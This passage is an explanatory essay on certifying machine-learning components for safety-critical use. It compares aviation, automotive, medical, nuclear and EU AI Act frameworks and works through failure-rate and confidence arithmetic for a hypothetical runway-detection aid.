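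AMLAS defines robustness as performing well on inputs that are similar but not identical to the training data. That covers a dirtier lens or a new airport with a standard runway. For conditions far from the training data, the safety argument has to rely on the rest of the aircraft.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows how much work a complete safety case takes. It applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and covers all 34 of the documents and other items the method requires. The car existed only in a simulator, and its ODD was deliberately minimal.

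### The weakest link in the runway case

By the rule of three, the 3,000 clean approaches support the claim of 1 in 1,000 if they are independent and typical of the airline's flights. The multiplication is the weaker step because it assumes that the pilot is equally good at noticing errors in all conditions.

Suppose 2% of landings are on wet runways at night, and that all the network's dangerous outlines occur there. A rate of 5% in those conditions would still average out at 1 in 1,000, and 60 clean approaches cannot rule it out. Glare also makes it harder for the pilot to see the real runway. If pilots miss 20% of dangerous outlines on wet nights instead of 1%, the overall risk is

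0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 2 in a million,

which is 20 times the target. To keep wet nights alone within the target, the team would need about 1,200 such approaches without a dangerous outline. Until it has them, it can remove wet runways at night from the ODD. That makes the aid less useful, but the remaining claim is one the evidence can support.

### Aviation: the W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. They write requirements from the whole aircraft down to its parts, then test from the parts back up. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. The team sets requirements for the data, collects them, trains the network and verifies it. It then converts the network into the version that will run in the aircraft and verifies that too. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains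 that applicants have to show that the conversion did not make the network worse.

The W-shaped process is clearer about what developers should produce than about how to produce it. Werner and colleagues found only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence, so they built the tables for their collision-avoidance prototype.

Aircraft software also has an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only at level C or below. EASA also does not lower the level a network must meet just because it is one part of a larger system. If the safety assessment finds that a wrong outline could cause a crash, it may not yet be possible to get the runway aid approved, even with the position check. The makers could try to limit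 it to uses where a wrong outline is less dangerous.

The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which a second proposal, due in 2026, was to apply to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September 2026, Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. EASA had also released a draft third issue of its guidance in June 2026, adding coverage of reinforcement learning and operations with no human present (EASA, 2026).

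The industry standard is late too. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give a target date of June 2026 and mention about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled data before release, at level C or below.

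The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Its first example was a small level D network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses on how developers work rather than on the finished network. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes and behaviour outside the ODD, and to show that the installed system meets them. These requirements are closer to what the runway team's tests can measure, but the applicant still has to propose the required values.

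### Roads, medicine and nuclear power

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. Most failures under distribution shift look like this. For example, a camera can work perfectly while the network misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Carmakers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have set and justified.

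ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles, including for datasets, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. UL 4600, a US standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. It gives developers of autonomous vehicles a long list of topics to address, such as what the vehicle does when it leaves its ODD. It requires an independent assessment but doesn't set a pass mark for safety.

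In its 2025 draft guidance on AI medical devices, the FDA asks for test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and for results by subgroup. The agency has recommended formal safety cases for infusion pumps, but it doesn't generally request them for AI devices.

Britain's nuclear industry justifies computer systems with evidence that the developers followed good practice and, separately, an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK nuclear regulator, finds problems with both. Good practice prevents faults in ordinary software because engineers can trace each requirement into the code. Nobody can trace "outline the runway" into a network's parameters, so following a standard gives less confidence. Independent assessors can do little more than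 test the network from outside, and a network that is right about one image may be wrong about a slightly different one.

Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to give the necessary confidence. This is right for the failure rates that nuclear safety systems need, but the argument about neighbouring images is weaker than it seems. Testing on a random sample puts an upper bound on the failure rate even if the network behaves erratically between images, so the real obstacles are sample size and distribution shift. Adelard's remedy avoids most of the dispute by focusing on the surrounding system, with monitors that limit what the AI can do. Adelard also warns against including a human merely as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

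### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure and of products, such as robot-assisted surgery, among high-risk uses. Article 10 of the Act requires the data for such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the places and circumstances of the intended use. Providers must check the data for gaps and for biases that could affect health and safety. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, but the Act gives no number for either. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

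These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope, so requirements for AI in machines will come through the EU's machinery rules.

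The Act also affects aircraft and cars indirectly, through the rules for those sectors. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The runway team should therefore read Article 10 as a guide to what aviation rules will require, while the maker of an AI surgical tool has to plan to comply with the Act itself.

| Framework | Data | New or changed conditions | Outside the ODD | Status in December 2026 |
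|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Complete and representative of the ODD | Quantified generalisation bounds (LM-04), robustness tests | State the limits and prohibited uses | Guidance in use, binding rules proposed |
| ISO 21448 | Enough scenarios to support the tests | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | Restrict the function or hand over control | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for each dataset | Test the AI and monitor it after release | Add safeguards around the AI | Published 2024 |
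| UL 4600 | Argue that the data are adequate | Argue that the learning is robust | Detect the exit and respond safely | Third edition, 2023 |
| FDA | Represent the intended patients | Independent test data, subgroup results | Describe limits in the labelling | Draft |
| EU AI Act | Relevant, representative, as complete as possible | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Fallback plans where suitable | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

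### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it. She proposed that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

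Independent review of the safety argument is the usual recommendation, but it helps only if the reviewers have the time, the data and the authority to reject a case. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence for more critical networks, up to verification by a separate organisation. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, but the adviser failed to stop it.

Another reply is to write the counter-arguments into the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who call these "defeaters", make them a central part of their method, Assurance 2.0. For the runway aid, one exchange might run as follows:

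- **Claim:** none of the 3,000 approaches produced a dangerous outline.
- **Counter-argument:** the annotators saw the network's outlines first and may have accepted one around a taxiway.
- **Answer:** software compared every outline with an airport map.
- **Remaining doubt:** the map may show a closed runway as open.

The team can settle the last point by checking the airports' notices for those dates. Such a specific doubt is more useful than a general statement that labels may contain errors, because a reviewer can see what would resolve it. The method doesn't remove confirmation bias. A team can choose counter-arguments it knows how to answer, so reviewers should add their own.

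### How confident is confident?

A regulator might reasonably ask for one figure for confidence in the whole case. Suppose the team is 95% confident in each of the six claims in the AMLAS table. If the doubts about the claims are independent, the team's confidence that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 74%. That confidence could be as high as 95% if all six rest on the same doubtful assumption, and it falls to 70% if no two claims can be false together. The team rarely knows which of these applies, and the 95% figures are mostly judgement.

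Researchers have proposed more elaborate calculations. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017, found that they could give implausible results, and advised against relying on them without further validation.

Rough numbers can still show which doubts matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the 3,000 test approaches were badly unrepresentative, and that the true rate of dangerous outlines would then be 1 in 20. Even if the rate is otherwise 1 in 1,000, the average is

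0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.35%,

or three and a half times the requirement. Most of that comes from the 5% doubt about the data. Another 3,000 approaches from the same source would hardly help, but a sample from a different airline would.

### Process in place of a threshold

Critics also object that standards prescribe how developers should work without setting how safe the result must be. A team could document its data, keep a development log and hold every review, and still produce a poor network. Adelard adds that methods change so quickly that any list of good practice may soon be out of date.

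The ED-324 committee's slides state that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds come from each system's safety assessment, as the runway aid's 1 in 1,000 did. A single threshold for all networks would make little sense, because the same error rate can be harmless in one aircraft and fatal in another. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the acceptable risk from an existing system, established standards, or the judgement of experts and users.

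Process evidence also supports the test results, because only access records can show that the developers had not seen the test images. But this defence of process evidence holds only when a threshold exists. If the runway team submits a complete set of documents without a limit on dangerous outlines, the regulator should send it back.
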